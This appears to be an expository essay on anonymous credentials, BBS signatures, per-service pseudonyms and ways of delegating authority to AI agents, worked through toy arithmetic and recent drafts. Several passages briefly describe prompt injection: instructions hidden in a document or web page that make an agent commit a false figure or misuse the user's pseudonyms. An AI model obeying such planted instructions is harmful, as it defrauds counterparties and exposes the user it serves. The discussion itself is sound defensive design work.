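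A large quantum computer could recover x and forge credentials, but it could not link the showings that Maria's agent made years earlier. Their unlinkability does not depend on any computational problem being hard, so even if the pharmacy archives the agent's proofs, later advances in computing will not expose who made them.

The other conditions concern how people use the scheme. If the device used the same r twice, it would send the same P twice. If it reused the random numbers inside the zero-knowledge proof, a service could calculate the hidden attributes from two answers. If the bank secretly used a separate public key for Maria's credential, any service would recognise her by the key it needed to check that credential. Holders can prevent this only if they can confirm that the bank uses the same key for everyone. Network addresses and rare attributes can still identify Maria, as they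 can with any credential.

People can also deceive a service that asks for two credentials by pooling theirs. If the job board requires a bank credential and a nursing diploma, Maria could supply the first and a friend the second, and the board would believe that one person had both. Camenisch and Van Herreweghen prevent this by having the holder prove that both credentials contain the same master secret, which the service never sees.

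### Other ways to issue the same credential

Most digital identity documents use simpler cryptography. In mobile driving licences and the SD-JWT format, the issuer hashes each attribute with a random string called a salt, then signs the list of hashes. The salt prevents a service from discovering Maria's date of birth by hashing every date in the past century. To reveal her country, Maria's device sends the signed list, the country and its salt, and the service checks that their hash is on the list. This allows selective disclosure with ordinary signatures, but services can recognise Maria because the signature and hashes are the same at every showing.

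The European Union's planned identity wallet works around this by having the issuer give each holder many copies of the credential, each with a different signature and key. The wallet uses each copy once. Bormann and Lehmann (2026), in *Enabling Anonymous Credentials for Digital Identity Wallets*, point out that issuers then have to manage these batches and wallets have to handle many keys. A dishonest issuer can also keep a list of the signatures it gave Maria and compare it with the services' records.

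Batches work better for a person who proves her age a few times a month than for an agent. Maria's sub-agent could use up thirty copies in a minute of searching for fares. It would then have to reuse a copy, which links two enquiries, or fetch more, which lets the bank see when she is active. Slamanig warns that fetching a credential just before using it can drastically reduce the anonymity set, because an issuer and a service can compare when it was issued and when it was used.

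A more recent approach keeps the issuer's ordinary signature and hides it inside a general-purpose zero-knowledge proof. Google's Longfellow does this for ECDSA, the signature scheme in most identity documents, and Microsoft's Crescent does it for ECDSA or RSA. The device expresses the whole signature check as a circuit, a long series of small arithmetic steps, and proves that it carried them out correctly on inputs it keeps secret. The result is as unlinkable as a BBS showing, and the issuer doesn't have to change anything. But these signatures weren't designed for such proofs, so the circuits are large and complicated.

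The time and size figures below are rough estimates by Bormann and Lehmann.

| Format | What repeats between showings | Can the issuer and services link showings? | Time and size of the proof | What the issuer must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salted hashes | The signature and all the hashes | Yes, and so can services without the issuer | No zero-knowledge proof | Nothing |
| Batch of single-use copies | Nothing, if the wallet uses each copy once | Yes | No zero-knowledge proof | It must keep issuing new copies |
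| BBS | Nothing | No | About 10 ms and 1 kB | It must adopt a new signature scheme |
| Proof over an ECDSA credential | Nothing | No | About 400 ms and 300 kB | Nothing |

For thirty fare enquiries, BBS would take about 0.3 seconds and 30 kB, while proofs over an ECDSA credential would take about 12 seconds and 9 MB. Someone proving her age at a website would hardly notice the difference, but it matters for an agent that makes hundreds of calls. BBS is therefore the better format for agents where an issuer supports it. Until issuers do, proofs over existing credentials are the only option in the table that is unlinkable against everyone and that Maria could use without her bank's cooperation.

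BBS also has practical weaknesses because it relies on pairings, which lack a proper standard and which the secure chips in phones don't support. A service can check a BBS proof without pairings if it knows the issuer's private key, which works when issuer and service are the same organisation. According to Slamanig, the messaging app Signal uses credentials checked with the issuer's private key for its private groups. In a newer variant, the issuer helps the holder complete a proof that anyone can check, but doesn't learn what the proof is for. This brings back some of the contact with the issuer that the 2001 design had removed. Tessaro compares BBS with three other pairing-based schemes and finds no clear winner. Some make it easier for several servers to share a signing key, for example, but have longer public keys.

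### Standards and the European wallet

Standards writers began with a variant called BBS+, which adds a random number to each signature because nobody had a correct general proof that plain BBS was secure. When a technology company asked about the security proofs in 2022, Tessaro and a colleague found a proof for plain BBS, and the draft standard switched to that simpler scheme.

*The BBS Signature Scheme* (2026), from the IRTF, the research body that works alongside the IETF, reached revision 10 in January and is still a draft. *Blind BBS Signatures* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026), a draft from June, covers the case in which the issuer signs a value it cannot see, such as Maria's master secret. The newest security proof gives its full guarantee only if the issuer derives e from the attributes instead of choosing it afresh each time, and Tessaro notes that the main draft's way of deriving e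 does not work with blind issuance. An implementer who wants the full guarantee with blind issuance would have to use a different derivation that does work with it.

W3C, the web's standards body, has a format for using BBS in its own credentials. The format, *Data Integrity BBS Cryptosuites v1.0*, was still a candidate draft when W3C (2026) published a new version in April.

The European wallet could bring anonymous credentials to the most people. The law that created it bars anyone from obtaining data that lets them track or link a user's transactions, and it requires support for techniques that ensure unlinkability. According to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a guide from Estonia's information system authority (RIA), every member state must offer a wallet within 24 months of the first implementing acts, so the deadline is expected at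 the end of 2026. Many will probably miss it. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* quotes a report on a joint test in which fewer than a quarter of the 27 states took part with working wallet applications.

The first wallets will not use anonymous credentials. Bormann and Lehmann give two reasons. For official identity documents, wallets may use only cryptography from an approved European list, which requires finished standards. The credential must also depend on a key inside certified hardware, so that nobody can copy it to another device, and the available secure chips support only ECDSA. On their closing slide, they argue that the law sets a goal that cannot be reached by the means the technical framework insists on.

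Two options for a second version of the wallet are now in the standards process at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. One is a proof over ordinary ECDSA credentials. The other combines a BBS signature from the issuer with an ECDSA signature from the phone's chip, and the wallet proves in zero knowledge that it has both. The chip only has to sign as usual, because the proof works on values the chip has already output. Bormann and Lehmann estimate that this combination takes about 400 milliseconds and between 1.5 and 175 kB, depending on the type of proof. *JWP-BBS* (Bormann, 2026) proposes a credential format in which the link to such a chip is optional. This would help agents that run on a server and have no phone chip.

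### What a showing costs an agent

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, measured BBS+ for credentials that describe AI agents. Each credential had sixteen attributes, such as the model the agent runs, the tools it may use and its limits. A company may want to prove that its agent has a certain approved tool without showing a competitor the complete list. On an Apple M2, an agent that revealed six attributes and hid ten took 14.66 milliseconds to make the proof, and the service took 13.80 milliseconds to check it.

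Zhou reports that BBS+ is 142 times slower to check than the conventional alternative, a short chain of certificates with ordinary Ed25519 signatures, which took 97 microseconds. Each Ed25519 signature takes about 33 microseconds to check, so the BBS+ check is more than 400 times slower than checking a single signature. Hiding attributes accounts for very little of the difference, because checking a BBS+ signature with all sixteen attributes visible already took 12.27 milliseconds.

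Maria would not notice the delay. Zhou gives 50 to 500 milliseconds as typical for an agent's call to a tool, and a run of several agents took about a minute, nearly all of it spent waiting for language models. Making and checking thirty proofs for fare enquiries would add less than a second. The extra computing load would fall mainly on the airline. If it received a thousand such calls a second, it would need about fourteen processor cores like the one in the test to check the proofs, but only a tenth of a core to check the certificate chains. This is another reason not to require a proof for fare enquiries.

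Privacy also depends on which six attributes the agent reveals. Zhou's certificates include the agent's identifier and its public key. If an agent showed either to two services, the services could link its actions despite the BBS+ proof.

### Facts that no issuer has signed

A credential covers only what an issuer knew when it signed, but agents often need to prove something about data they have just looked up. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) tested a gateway for this purpose. In the main example, a trading agent prepares an order for a client, and a risk agent must confirm that the order is worth no more than $10 million. The trading agent commits to the amount and proves that the committed number is within the limit, so the risk agent learns only that the order passes.

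The 608-byte proof took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 to check on one virtual processor. The gateway includes the order's reference number in the hash that produces the challenge, so an agent cannot use the proof for a different order. Attempts to alter a proof, replay it or obtain one for an order of $12.5 million all failed, as did 2,000 randomised forgeries.

These proofs are faster than Zhou's partly because they involve no issuer's signature, but Gopalakrishna considers the resulting gap more serious than the computation they require. The proof covers only the number inside the commitment, which nothing ties to the company's records. Someone might plant instructions in a document that the trading agent reads, telling it to commit to $7 million when the order is for $12.5 million, and the proof would still be valid even though the conclusion drawn from it was false.

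Maria's agent could face the same problem if the job board asked whether she earns more than €40,000. An agent that had read her payslip on her laptop could prove only that it had committed to some number above 40,000, and an agent with no payslip could prove that too. If her bank, which receives her salary, had signed the amount as a sixth attribute, the proof would be about the bank's figure rather than one the agent supplied.

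For data that changes too often to put in a credential, Gopalakrishna prefers to run the proving software next to the database and have the database's owner sign each commitment, so the agent never handles the value itself. A second method is for the owner to give the agent a signed value, which the agent can see but can keep hidden from other agents. A third method runs the prover in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that can certify which program it is running. The certificate contains a hash of the commitment, and the proof depends on a hash of the certificate, so an attacker cannot replace one without the other. This method has so far run only with a simulated certifying authority, not on real enclave hardware. Even on real hardware, the certificate would identify the program but not show that it had received genuine data, so the enclave would need its own encrypted connection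 to the database.

Signing each commitment with an ordinary signature would also reduce Maria's privacy, because the owner of the database would recognise its signature if the job board sent it back. If the owner signed the salary with BBS instead, Maria's agent could prove that the figure was genuine and above €40,000, and neither the owner nor the board could tell whose it was.

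## Giving the agent a different pseudonym at each service

When Maria's agent returns to the job board after a week, it can prove again that her bank has vouched for her. But the new proof can't be linked to last week's, so the board cannot tell which applicant has returned or show the agent the applications it filed. An agent that reserved forty seats with forty unlinkable proofs would look to the airline like forty customers. *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) gives other reasons for a service to recognise a returning holder, including security monitoring, saved settings and billing.

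An ordinary account with a made-up username would let the board recognise the agent, and if the agent used a different username at the pharmacy, the pharmacy could not link the two. But Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat (2025) point out in *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials* that the board would have no assurance that a real person stood behind the account. One person could open hundreds of such accounts. The paper argues that pseudonyms in the European wallet would have no use without that assurance, since websites already accept made-up accounts at no extra cost.

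A per-service pseudonym provides the assurance. This identifier stays the same at one service, but nobody can match it with the holder's identifiers elsewhere. The agent sends it with a proof that the holder has a credential.

### Three kinds of pseudonym

ABC4Trust, a European research project on anonymous credentials, distinguished three kinds of cryptographic pseudonym.

| Kind | What the holder computes it from | What the job board can be sure of |
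|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | A secret key | The returning agent has the same key as before |
| Certified | A secret key that also underlies a credential | The same, and an issuer has vouched for the key's holder |
| Scope-exclusive | A secret key and a string that names the scope | Each key has only one pseudonym for that string |

Attribution needs pseudonyms that are both certified and scope-exclusive. Kalos and Bernstein's draft, which extends BBS credentials, can produce them. It calls the string a context identifier. If the job board sets this string, Maria's agent has one pseudonym there. If the agent chose its own, it could appear as a new applicant whenever it liked, although nobody else could take over an identity it had used.

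One pseudonym per service can be too few, since someone might want to separate family purchases from business orders at the same shop. Mayrhofer and colleagues add an index to the context, so that a person has one pseudonym for index 1 and an unlinkable one for index 2. The shop sets the maximum index.

### Computing a pseudonym

In the simplest version, which Tessaro describes, the device hashes the context identifier to a point on the elliptic curve and multiplies that point by a secret number. The secret is one of the hidden attributes in the BBS credential, such as Maria's master secret. Kalos and Bernstein use a separate attribute, the pseudonym secret, so that a holder could disclose it to a monitor without revealing her other secrets.

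A toy version can use powers modulo 23 in place of multiples of a point. Suppose Maria's secret is 7. The pharmacy's name hashes to 4, so her pseudonym there is 4⁷ mod 23 = 8. The airline's name hashes to 9, so her pseudonym there is 9⁷ mod 23 = 4. Her agent gets the same results every time, so the pharmacy can file her records under the pseudonym 8 and the airline under 4.

With numbers this small, the two companies could discover that they share a customer. They would raise 4 to successive powers until they reached 8, at the seventh power, and then raise 9 to the seventh power to get the airline's 4. On the curve in the BBS drafts, the secret is one of more than 10⁷⁶ possible values. Some methods are much faster than trying them all, but the IRTF draft's two estimates of the curve's security still correspond to about 2¹¹⁷ and 2¹²⁶ steps on an ordinary computer.

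Hashing the service's name is also essential. The airline's point, 9, is the eighth power of the pharmacy's point, 4, modulo 23. Anyone who knows this can raise the pharmacy's pseudonym, 8, to the eighth power and get the airline's pseudonym, 4, without learning the secret. If services could choose their own points, two of them could choose a pair with a known relation and match all their customers. Hashing prevents this because nobody knows how the resulting points are related.

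Mayrhofer and colleagues adapt the usual test of unlinkability to pseudonyms. A scheme passes if a service can do hardly better than chance at guessing which of two people registered in a given context, even when it can ask both for their pseudonyms in any other context and cooperate with the issuer. The BBS pseudonym passes if the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption holds, meaning that nobody can feasibly tell whether two points are the same multiple of two other points.

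The June 2026 draft generalises the formula to a list of secrets, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The device hashes the context identifier twice, once to a point H and once to a number z, and computes

pseudonym = (s₀ + s₁z + s₂z² + …) × H

With a single secret, this is the version in the toy example. The extra secrets give limited protection against quantum computers.

### Where the secret comes from

Maria's device and her bank each contribute part of the secret. The device picks a random number, 3, and sends the bank a commitment to it, as it does for the master secret. The bank picks 4 and adds it to the hidden 3 as it signs. It can do this without learning the 3 because the commitment is a sum of points, to which it adds four times the appropriate point. It sends the 4 back with the signature, and the device computes the secret, 3 + 4 = 7. The bank never learns the 3 or the 7, so it cannot compute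 Maria's pseudonyms.

The number the bank adds protects Maria from impersonation. A thief who copied the device's 3 could apply to the bank for his own credential with the same number. If the bank signed it unchanged, he would have Maria's pseudonym at every service and could place orders under it. But the bank adds a different number for him, say 9, so his secret is 12, which counts as 1 because exponents repeat after eleven steps. His pseudonym at the pharmacy is therefore 4¹ = 4 instead of Maria's 8. This defence assumes that the bank is honest and uses a different number for each customer. If there is a list of secrets, the bank adds its number only to the last one.

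The same mechanism causes a problem when the credential expires. If the bank added a new number at renewal, no service would recognize Maria's agent. Kalos and Bernstein allow the bank to reuse the old number for a customer who wants to keep her pseudonyms. But if customers can choose, someone banned from a service could ask for a new number and return under a new pseudonym. Mayrhofer and colleagues therefore make the issuer responsible for ensuring that each person always has the same hidden value. The issuer can keep a record or have the holder carry the value over from her old credential without revealing it.

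Anyone who obtained Maria's secret, the 7, could compute her pseudonym at every service whose name they knew, and find her in databases that leaked years earlier. The secret therefore needs strong protection, but Maria also has to be able to move it to a new phone, or she would lose her accounts if she lost the old phone. Mayrhofer and colleagues decided against computing pseudonyms from the key in the phone's secure chip because that key can never leave the chip. An agent on a rented server has no such chip, and if the agent held the secret, its operator might have it too.

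### Proving that the pseudonym is genuine

Austria has given its residents a different identifier for each sector of public administration since 2004. Its citizen card once stored a value from which people could compute these identifiers themselves. *bPk#* (Krenn, Lesaignoux and Ramacher, 2026) reports that people could not prove they had computed an identifier correctly, and that a service could not distinguish a genuine identifier from a random string. People could therefore log in under any identifier they liked.

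The BBS draft avoids this by extending the proof that accompanies every showing. Maria's device already proves that it knows the hidden attributes in her credential. It now also proves that the pseudonym is H multiplied by one of them, the pseudonym secret. In the toy example, with a challenge from the pharmacy, the additional part works as follows:

1. The device picks a random number, 6, and sends 4⁶ mod 23 = 2. It uses the same 6 to mask the secret in the proof about the credential.
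2. The pharmacy replies with a random challenge, 3.
3. The device answers with 6 + 3 × 7 = 27, which is 5 modulo 11.
4. The pharmacy checks that 4⁵ and 2 × 8³ leave the same remainder. Both leave 12. It then uses the same answer, 5, to check the credential.

If the pseudonym contained a different secret from the credential, a single answer could pass both checks for only one of the eleven possible challenges. With realistic numbers, a cheater would almost never get that challenge. So the pharmacy learns that pseudonym 8 belongs to somebody with a credential from the bank, but not who that is.

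The calculation is fast. Krenn and colleagues built a similar system for Austria. On mid-range hardware from 2022, it produced a pseudonym with its proof in less than 5 milliseconds and checked them in less than 10.

### Tying a request to the pseudonym

In 1999, Lysyanskaya and colleagues listed signing with a pseudonym as an optional but desirable feature. In the BBS drafts, the agent signs a message by putting it in the presentation header, a field that can hold any text. The device computes the challenge by hashing the presentation header together with the pseudonym, the context identifier, the revealed attributes and the first messages of the proof. If anyone changes any of these afterwards, the proof fails.

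Suppose Maria's agent buys a ticket for €140. It could fill the presentation header with the flight, date, price, airline's name and a random number that the airline has just supplied. The airline checks the proof and stores it with everything needed to check it again. If Maria later disputes the order, a court can repeat the check with the bank's public key. The airline could not have changed the price to €400, because the hash would no longer match. It also could not have invented the whole record, which would have been possible if it had chosen the challenge itself.

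The strength of the evidence depends on what the agent puts in the header. If the header included only the random number, the airline could prove that the holder of pseudonym 4 had contacted it, but not what the holder had ordered. If the agent prepares a proof before it contacts the service, there is no such number to prevent replays, so the service has to check that it has never accepted the same header before.

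The service can read the whole header, so a shared trace identifier, or anything else distinctive in it, can make the agent's separate pseudonyms linkable.

Even a detailed header shows only that someone with the secret behind pseudonym 4 approved the order. If Maria, her agent and the sub-agent all used that secret, any of them could have approved it.

### Choosing the context

The choice of context identifier determines which actions a service can link.

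| Context identifier | Example | What becomes linkable | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per service | The job board's domain name | All activity under that pseudonym at the board | Showing an applicant her earlier applications |
| One per session | The airline's domain name and a session number | Requests within one session | Keeping a selection of flights while the agent compares them |
| One per sector | "Pharmacies" | Activity at every pharmacy | Preventing a patient from filling one prescription twice |

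The job board needs one context for the whole service. At the airline, Maria must eventually give her name, which the airline can then link to everything stored under the same pseudonym. If the sub-agent had used that pseudonym for thirty fare enquiries, the airline would know they were hers. The sub-agent should therefore search without a pseudonym, or with one that lasts a single session, and Maria's agent should use the permanent one only for the booking.

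Cirkovic (2025) found in *Enhancing Privacy in Decentralized Identity Management* that Switzerland's electronic learner's licence contained a permanent identifier, so driving instructors could compare records and follow a learner from one instructor to another. This problem calls for one context per service, and Cirkovic built a prototype that gives the learner a different pseudonym with each service.

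Austria's system treats each sector as a context and gives a person a different identifier in each one. A central authority encrypts the person's registration number with a secret key, then hashes the result together with a public identifier for the sector. Offices in the same sector see the same identifier, but offices in different sectors need the authority's help to match their files. Private companies have been able to use the system since 2018, and the authority now answers more than 2.5 billion requests a year. It therefore learns who logs in where, when and how often, and an intruder who read its records could profile millions of people. In the redesign by Krenn and colleagues, people compute their own identifiers, and the authority is involved only when someone has to link identifiers across sectors or find out whose they are.

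The mathematics allows services to share a context. If the pharmacy and the airline both asked for a pseudonym for "loyalty-partners", Maria's agent would send them the same one. Kalos and Bernstein allow this deliberately, for groups of services that need to recognise the same holder. A dishonest pharmacy could also ask for a pseudonym in the airline's context. It would receive 4, the same pseudonym the airline has for Maria, and could look her up in a leaked copy of the airline's database.

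The agent therefore has to check the context identifier before using it. Mayrhofer and colleagues recommend using the service's domain name as the identifier and comparing it with the name in the TLS certificate the website presents when it opens an encrypted connection. An agent connected to the pharmacy's site would then refuse to compute a pseudonym for the airline or for "loyalty-partners". To check an identifier for a sector, the agent would need a trusted list of the sector's members. Austria defines its sectors by regulation.

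Ordinary code should make this comparison, not the language model that runs the agent, because text on a web page could cause the model to accept a different context. If one company ran a pharmacy and a job board under the same domain name, the check would still pass because both services would share a context.

### Stored pseudonyms and quantum computers

Someone who copies the pharmacy's database today could keep it until large quantum computers exist, then use one to work out Maria's secret from her pseudonym at the pharmacy and compute her pseudonyms everywhere else. BBS showings without a pseudonym would remain unlinkable, so adding a pseudonym gives up some of BBS's protection.

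Mayrhofer and colleagues attribute this loss to the rule of one pseudonym per context. If a certified pseudonym does not have to be unique, it can be a commitment made with fresh randomness, from which no computer can extract the secret. But a scope-exclusive pseudonym must be the same every time the device generates it for a given context, so the device cannot add fresh randomness.

Kalos and Bernstein's list of secrets restores part of the protection. If Maria has two secrets, 3 and 2, the multiplier for each context is 3 + 2z, modulo 11.

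| Service | Name hashes to H | Name hashes to z | Multiplier | Pseudonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | 4 | 2 | 7 | 4⁷ mod 23 = 8 |
| Airline | 9 | 5 | 2 | 9² mod 23 = 12 |
| Job board | 2 | 3 | 9 | 2⁹ mod 23 = 6 |

A quantum computer could recover the multipliers from the pseudonyms. The pharmacy's 7 and the airline's 2 would not show whether the customer was the same, because for any two multipliers, some pair of secrets produces both. But the job board's record would link all three. Only the secrets 3 and 2 fit the pharmacy and the airline, and they give a multiplier of 9 at the job board, which matches its record. A stranger's multiplier would match by chance one time in eleven here, and almost never with realistic numbers.

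In general, N secrets protect pseudonyms in up to N contexts. The draft gives the limit once as fewer than N and once as no more than N, and it does not yet include a proof. The algebra supports the limit of N, since some list of N secrets fits any N multipliers.

Maria must choose N when the bank issues her credential. The bank signs N, and every service checks that her device has used the whole list. Without this check, she could leave out the 2 and appear at the pharmacy under a second pseudonym, 4³ mod 23 = 18. Services also see N, and an unusual value would make her easier to recognise, so an issuer should give all its customers the same N.

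Each extra secret adds 32 bytes to every proof, so a list long enough for a hundred contexts adds about 3 kB. A hundred contexts may be enough for a person's regular accounts, but an agent that opened a new one for every session could use them up in a day, which is another reason to make fare enquiries without a pseudonym.

Mayrhofer and colleagues also describe a pseudonym that does not need a list. The device computes it with HMAC-SHA256, a standard hash function used with a secret key, and uses a general-purpose zero-knowledge proof to show that the key is the one in the credential. Known quantum attacks cannot recover a long random key from HMAC outputs, however many contexts the key is used in. These proofs are far slower and larger than BBS proofs. Still, this method is the better choice for Maria's agent where services accept it, because the agent needs a pseudonym only a few times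 in its three errands and her medical records may stay sensitive for decades.

Quantum computers would also weaken the airline's evidence. Someone who used one to recover the bank's private key and Maria's multiplier could produce a valid proof attributing any order to pseudonym 12. A court could then rely on an old proof only if other evidence, such as a secure timestamp, showed that it was made before such computers existed.

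To prevent such forgeries, issuers will eventually need credentials that quantum computers cannot break. Many proposed replacements use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The security of these schemes depends on hard problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. Designers often choose structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes keys and proofs shorter.

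In November 2026, researchers found a weakness in that structure. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported that Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find the attack, which requires a quantum computer. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), by a panel of cryptographers, explains that making keys longer adds much less security against quantum computers than experts had believed. Against the current US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the attack needs far more computation than older attacks that are themselves far from practical. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) likewise concludes that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography. However, the panel expects the attack to be improved. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and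 some of its other results strengthen the case for them.

These assessments concern encryption and signature standards, so designers of lattice credentials will have to work out how the attack affects their own schemes. CIRG advises building systems in which operators can quickly replace a broken scheme. This would let Maria's bank switch to a new kind of signature before anyone could forge the old one, but it would not protect pseudonyms that services had already stored.

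CIRG also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. An attacker has to break both parts of a well-designed hybrid to read an encrypted message. But if Maria's agent sent each service an elliptic-curve pseudonym and a lattice pseudonym side by side, an attacker who broke either kind could link her records. To prevent this, the device would have to combine the two values into a single pseudonym, reveal only that pseudonym, and prove that the computation was correct.

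## Giving an agent authority without giving it the user's master secret

For Maria's agent to renew a prescription while she sleeps, either the agent must use her master secret or services must have another reason to accept its requests. Handing over the secret is simplest, but the cryptographers who designed anonymous credentials took steps to discourage it.

### Lending as an attack

In a 1999 paper, Lysyanskaya and colleagues worried that people would share the credential for one online subscription with all their friends, or lend out a driving licence. They accepted that no system can prevent this, so they required that lending a credential also mean giving away the lender's master secret. That secret could also be the key for her legal signature, which would let the borrower sign contracts in her name. A certification authority checks at registration that each user has such a key, so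 that everyone has something to lose by lending.

Formally, if a borrower, Bob, can use a credential issued to someone else, then anyone who can run Bob's program, rewind it and run it again must be able to extract the lender's master secret. They recover the secret from the program's answers to two different challenges.

In Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's basic 2001 system, showing a credential requires the user's master secret and some values specific to that credential. A friend with these for one credential still could not use the others, so the paper adds two optional deterrents to sharing. The first puts at risk something valuable outside the system, such as the key to a bank account. The user encrypts that key so that her master secret will decrypt it, and the authority publishes the result. Because not everyone has such a key, the paper also introduces all-or-nothing sharing, in which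 each organisation publishes the user's credential with an encrypted copy of the secrets needed to use it. A friend who learns the user's master secret can then decrypt every entry and take over the user's whole identity.

A toy version of the encryption uses powers modulo 23. If Maria's master secret is 5, her public key is 2⁵ mod 23 = 9. Her device picks the numbers 3 and 2 at random and publishes 9² × 3 mod 23 = 13 and 2² = 4, along with the credential's secrets, masked by a hash of the 3. Anyone who knows the 5 can compute 4⁵ mod 23 = 12, divide 13 by 12 to get 3, and remove the mask. The masked secrets include the 5. Standard definitions of secure encryption do not cover keys that encrypt themselves, so Camenisch and Lysyanskaya defined "circular encryption" and proved that adding the hash achieves it. The device also has to hide the 9, or organisations could link Maria's entries by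 her public key. With a 1,024-bit modulus, these steps raise the number of exponentiations needed to set up a pseudonym to about 200.

These deterrents assume that an honest user has no reason to lend her credentials, but Maria wants her agent to buy a ticket. Under all-or-nothing sharing, she would have to give it every credential she owns for that one purchase.

Even without the deterrents, her bank credential alone would give the agent too much power. The agent would need her pseudonym secret to make proofs, and the same secret produces her pseudonym at every service. Someone who hijacked the agent through instructions hidden on an airline's web page could order medicine from her pharmacy account or read her job applications. If separate software kept the secret out of the language model's reach, the hijacker could not copy it, but could still make the agent request proofs.

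It would also be hard to revoke the agent's authority. In *Practical Delegatable Anonymous Credentials From Equivalence Class Signatures* (2023), Mir, Slamanig and colleagues compare this to a manager who gives a secretary her signing key so that he can complete some documents. He can then sign anything in her name, and she can stop him only by revoking the key for herself too. Maria would need a new secret and new pseudonyms at every service.

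### Four ways to delegate

Maria can let the agent act without giving it her master secret. An operator that hosts the agent can link the agent's actions whichever arrangement she chooses, so the table omits the operator.

| Arrangement | What a hijacked agent could do | Who could link its actions at different services | When Maria must be online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her phone makes each proof on request | Obtain any proof that the phone's rules allow | Nobody but Maria | Her phone, for every proof |
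| An issuer gives the agent its own credential | Use it at any service, within its limits, until it expires or the issuer revokes it | Nobody, if many agents have the same limits | When the issuer signs |
| Maria signs a limited mandate | Act within the mandate until it expires | Every service that sees her public key, unless she signs with pseudonyms | When she signs |
| Maria passes on a delegatable credential | Use it within its limits, and pass it on if she allowed that | Nobody, or in some schemes whoever delegated it | When she delegates |

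If the phone makes the proofs, the agent sends it the service's name, the order and the service's random number. The phone checks the order against Maria's rules and returns a proof. The deterrents against lending do not affect this arrangement, because the secret never leaves the phone. The airline receives the same kind of proof it would receive if Maria had ordered in person, so its record attributes the order to her but does not show that an agent was involved.

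If the phone asked Maria to approve each request, she might start approving them without reading them, a problem South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue". They recommend fixed rules for routine cases and prompts for rare or sensitive ones. A language model can help write the rules. Maria types that the flight must cost less than €150 and land before ten on Tuesday, the model turns this into a structured policy, and she corrects and approves it. Ordinary code then enforces the policy.

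When the agent makes the connection, the phone cannot check which website is at the other end, so a hijacked agent could ask for Maria's pharmacy pseudonym and send it to someone else. A separate list of permitted services for each errand would at least prevent this during the flight search.

An agent with its own credential does not depend on the phone. Maria's bank could sign a credential for a secret that the agent's software generates, with attributes stating that the agent acts for a customer and may spend up to a certain amount. The bank could revoke this credential without affecting Maria's. But the bank would learn that she uses an agent and what it may do. The agent's proofs would also be linkable if no other agent had the same limits, such as a €150 flight allowance that expires on Tuesday, so the bank would have to offer a few standard limits. The agent's pseudonyms would differ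 from Maria's, so she would have to tell the pharmacy, from her own account, to accept the agent's pseudonym.

### Signing a mandate without a permanent key

With a mandate, Maria decides the limits herself. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), an internet draft from June, describes a system in which the user signs a list of permitted actions, a list of prohibitions, a time window and a hash of the operator's instructions to the agent. A tamper-evident log records the signed mandate before the agent starts. This is meant to protect users from operators, who today hold the only record of what a user authorised. Because it is hard to know beforehand what an agent will need, the agent first rehearses the task in a sandbox with no real access. Software records everything the agent tries to reach, and the user approves a plain-language summary.

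But Nelson's format requires each mandate to include the user's public key, so that others can check the signature. If Maria signed a mandate for each errand, the pharmacy, the job board and the airline would all receive the same key and could use it to match their records. Anyone able to read the log could group her mandates by key and find the prescription, the job applications and the trip together, without access to the companies' databases. The delegation token that South and colleagues propose can have the same effect, since it can contain a hash of the user's identity token.

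A new key for every mandate would remove the link, but the service would not know whether anyone had vouched for the signer. Maria's phone can solve both problems by signing the mandate with her per-service pseudonym:

1. The agent's software generates a new key pair for the job board and sends the public key to the phone.
2. The phone writes a mandate that allows this key to file and edit applications until Friday. It puts the mandate in the presentation header of a proof made under Maria's pseudonym at the board.
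3. The agent gives the proof to the board, which checks it once.
4. The agent signs each later request with its new key, including a random number from the board. The board checks the signature and confirms that the mandate covers the request.

The phone can then stay off until Friday. A thief who copied the mandate could not use it without the agent's key, and someone who hijacked the agent could file bad applications but could not use the mandate at the pharmacy. The pharmacy would receive a different pseudonym, proof and agent key, so the two companies would have nothing to match as long as the mandates contain no distinctive wording. The board's records would also show that the principal approved the mandate under a pseudonym and that the agent sent the request using its own key.

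Such a mandate works at one service, which Maria has to name in advance. If the sub-agent finds a cheap fare on an airline she didn't name, it must request another mandate from the phone.

A delegatable anonymous credential avoids this. As Mir and colleagues describe it, Maria could use her credential from the bank to give a restricted one to her agent, which could give another to the sub-agent. Each would make its own proofs at any service, and the service would see the bank's public key but not Maria's or her agent's. Their scheme would also let Maria limit how many times others pass the credential on. In some earlier schemes, anyone who delegates a credential can recognise when the recipient later uses it. Maria might welcome that for her own agent. But if a company hosted her agent and the agent delegated to a sub-agent elsewhere, the company could track the sub-agent too.

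Maria can use different arrangements for different tasks. Buying the ticket and renewing the prescription each take one or two proofs and could do real damage if they went wrong, so her phone should make those proofs. Applying for jobs takes days at a single site, so it suits a pseudonymous mandate. The case for a delegatable credential is strongest for the sub-agent, because it may need to hold a seat on whichever airline is cheapest.

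### One pseudonym per person or one per agent

Suppose Maria has a second agent, which watches the airline's site for refunds. If both agents act under the pseudonym derived from her secret, the airline sees one customer. It can apply one limit to both agents, and the refund agent can find the ticket the other agent bought. But the airline also learns that the two agents have the same owner, which Maria may not want if one of them handles her employer's travel.

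If each of a user's agents has its own secret and pseudonym, the airline cannot tell that the agents belong to the same user. It can still tell which agent made a disputed booking, which it could not do if the agents shared a pseudonym. But one user with many agents could then pose as many customers.

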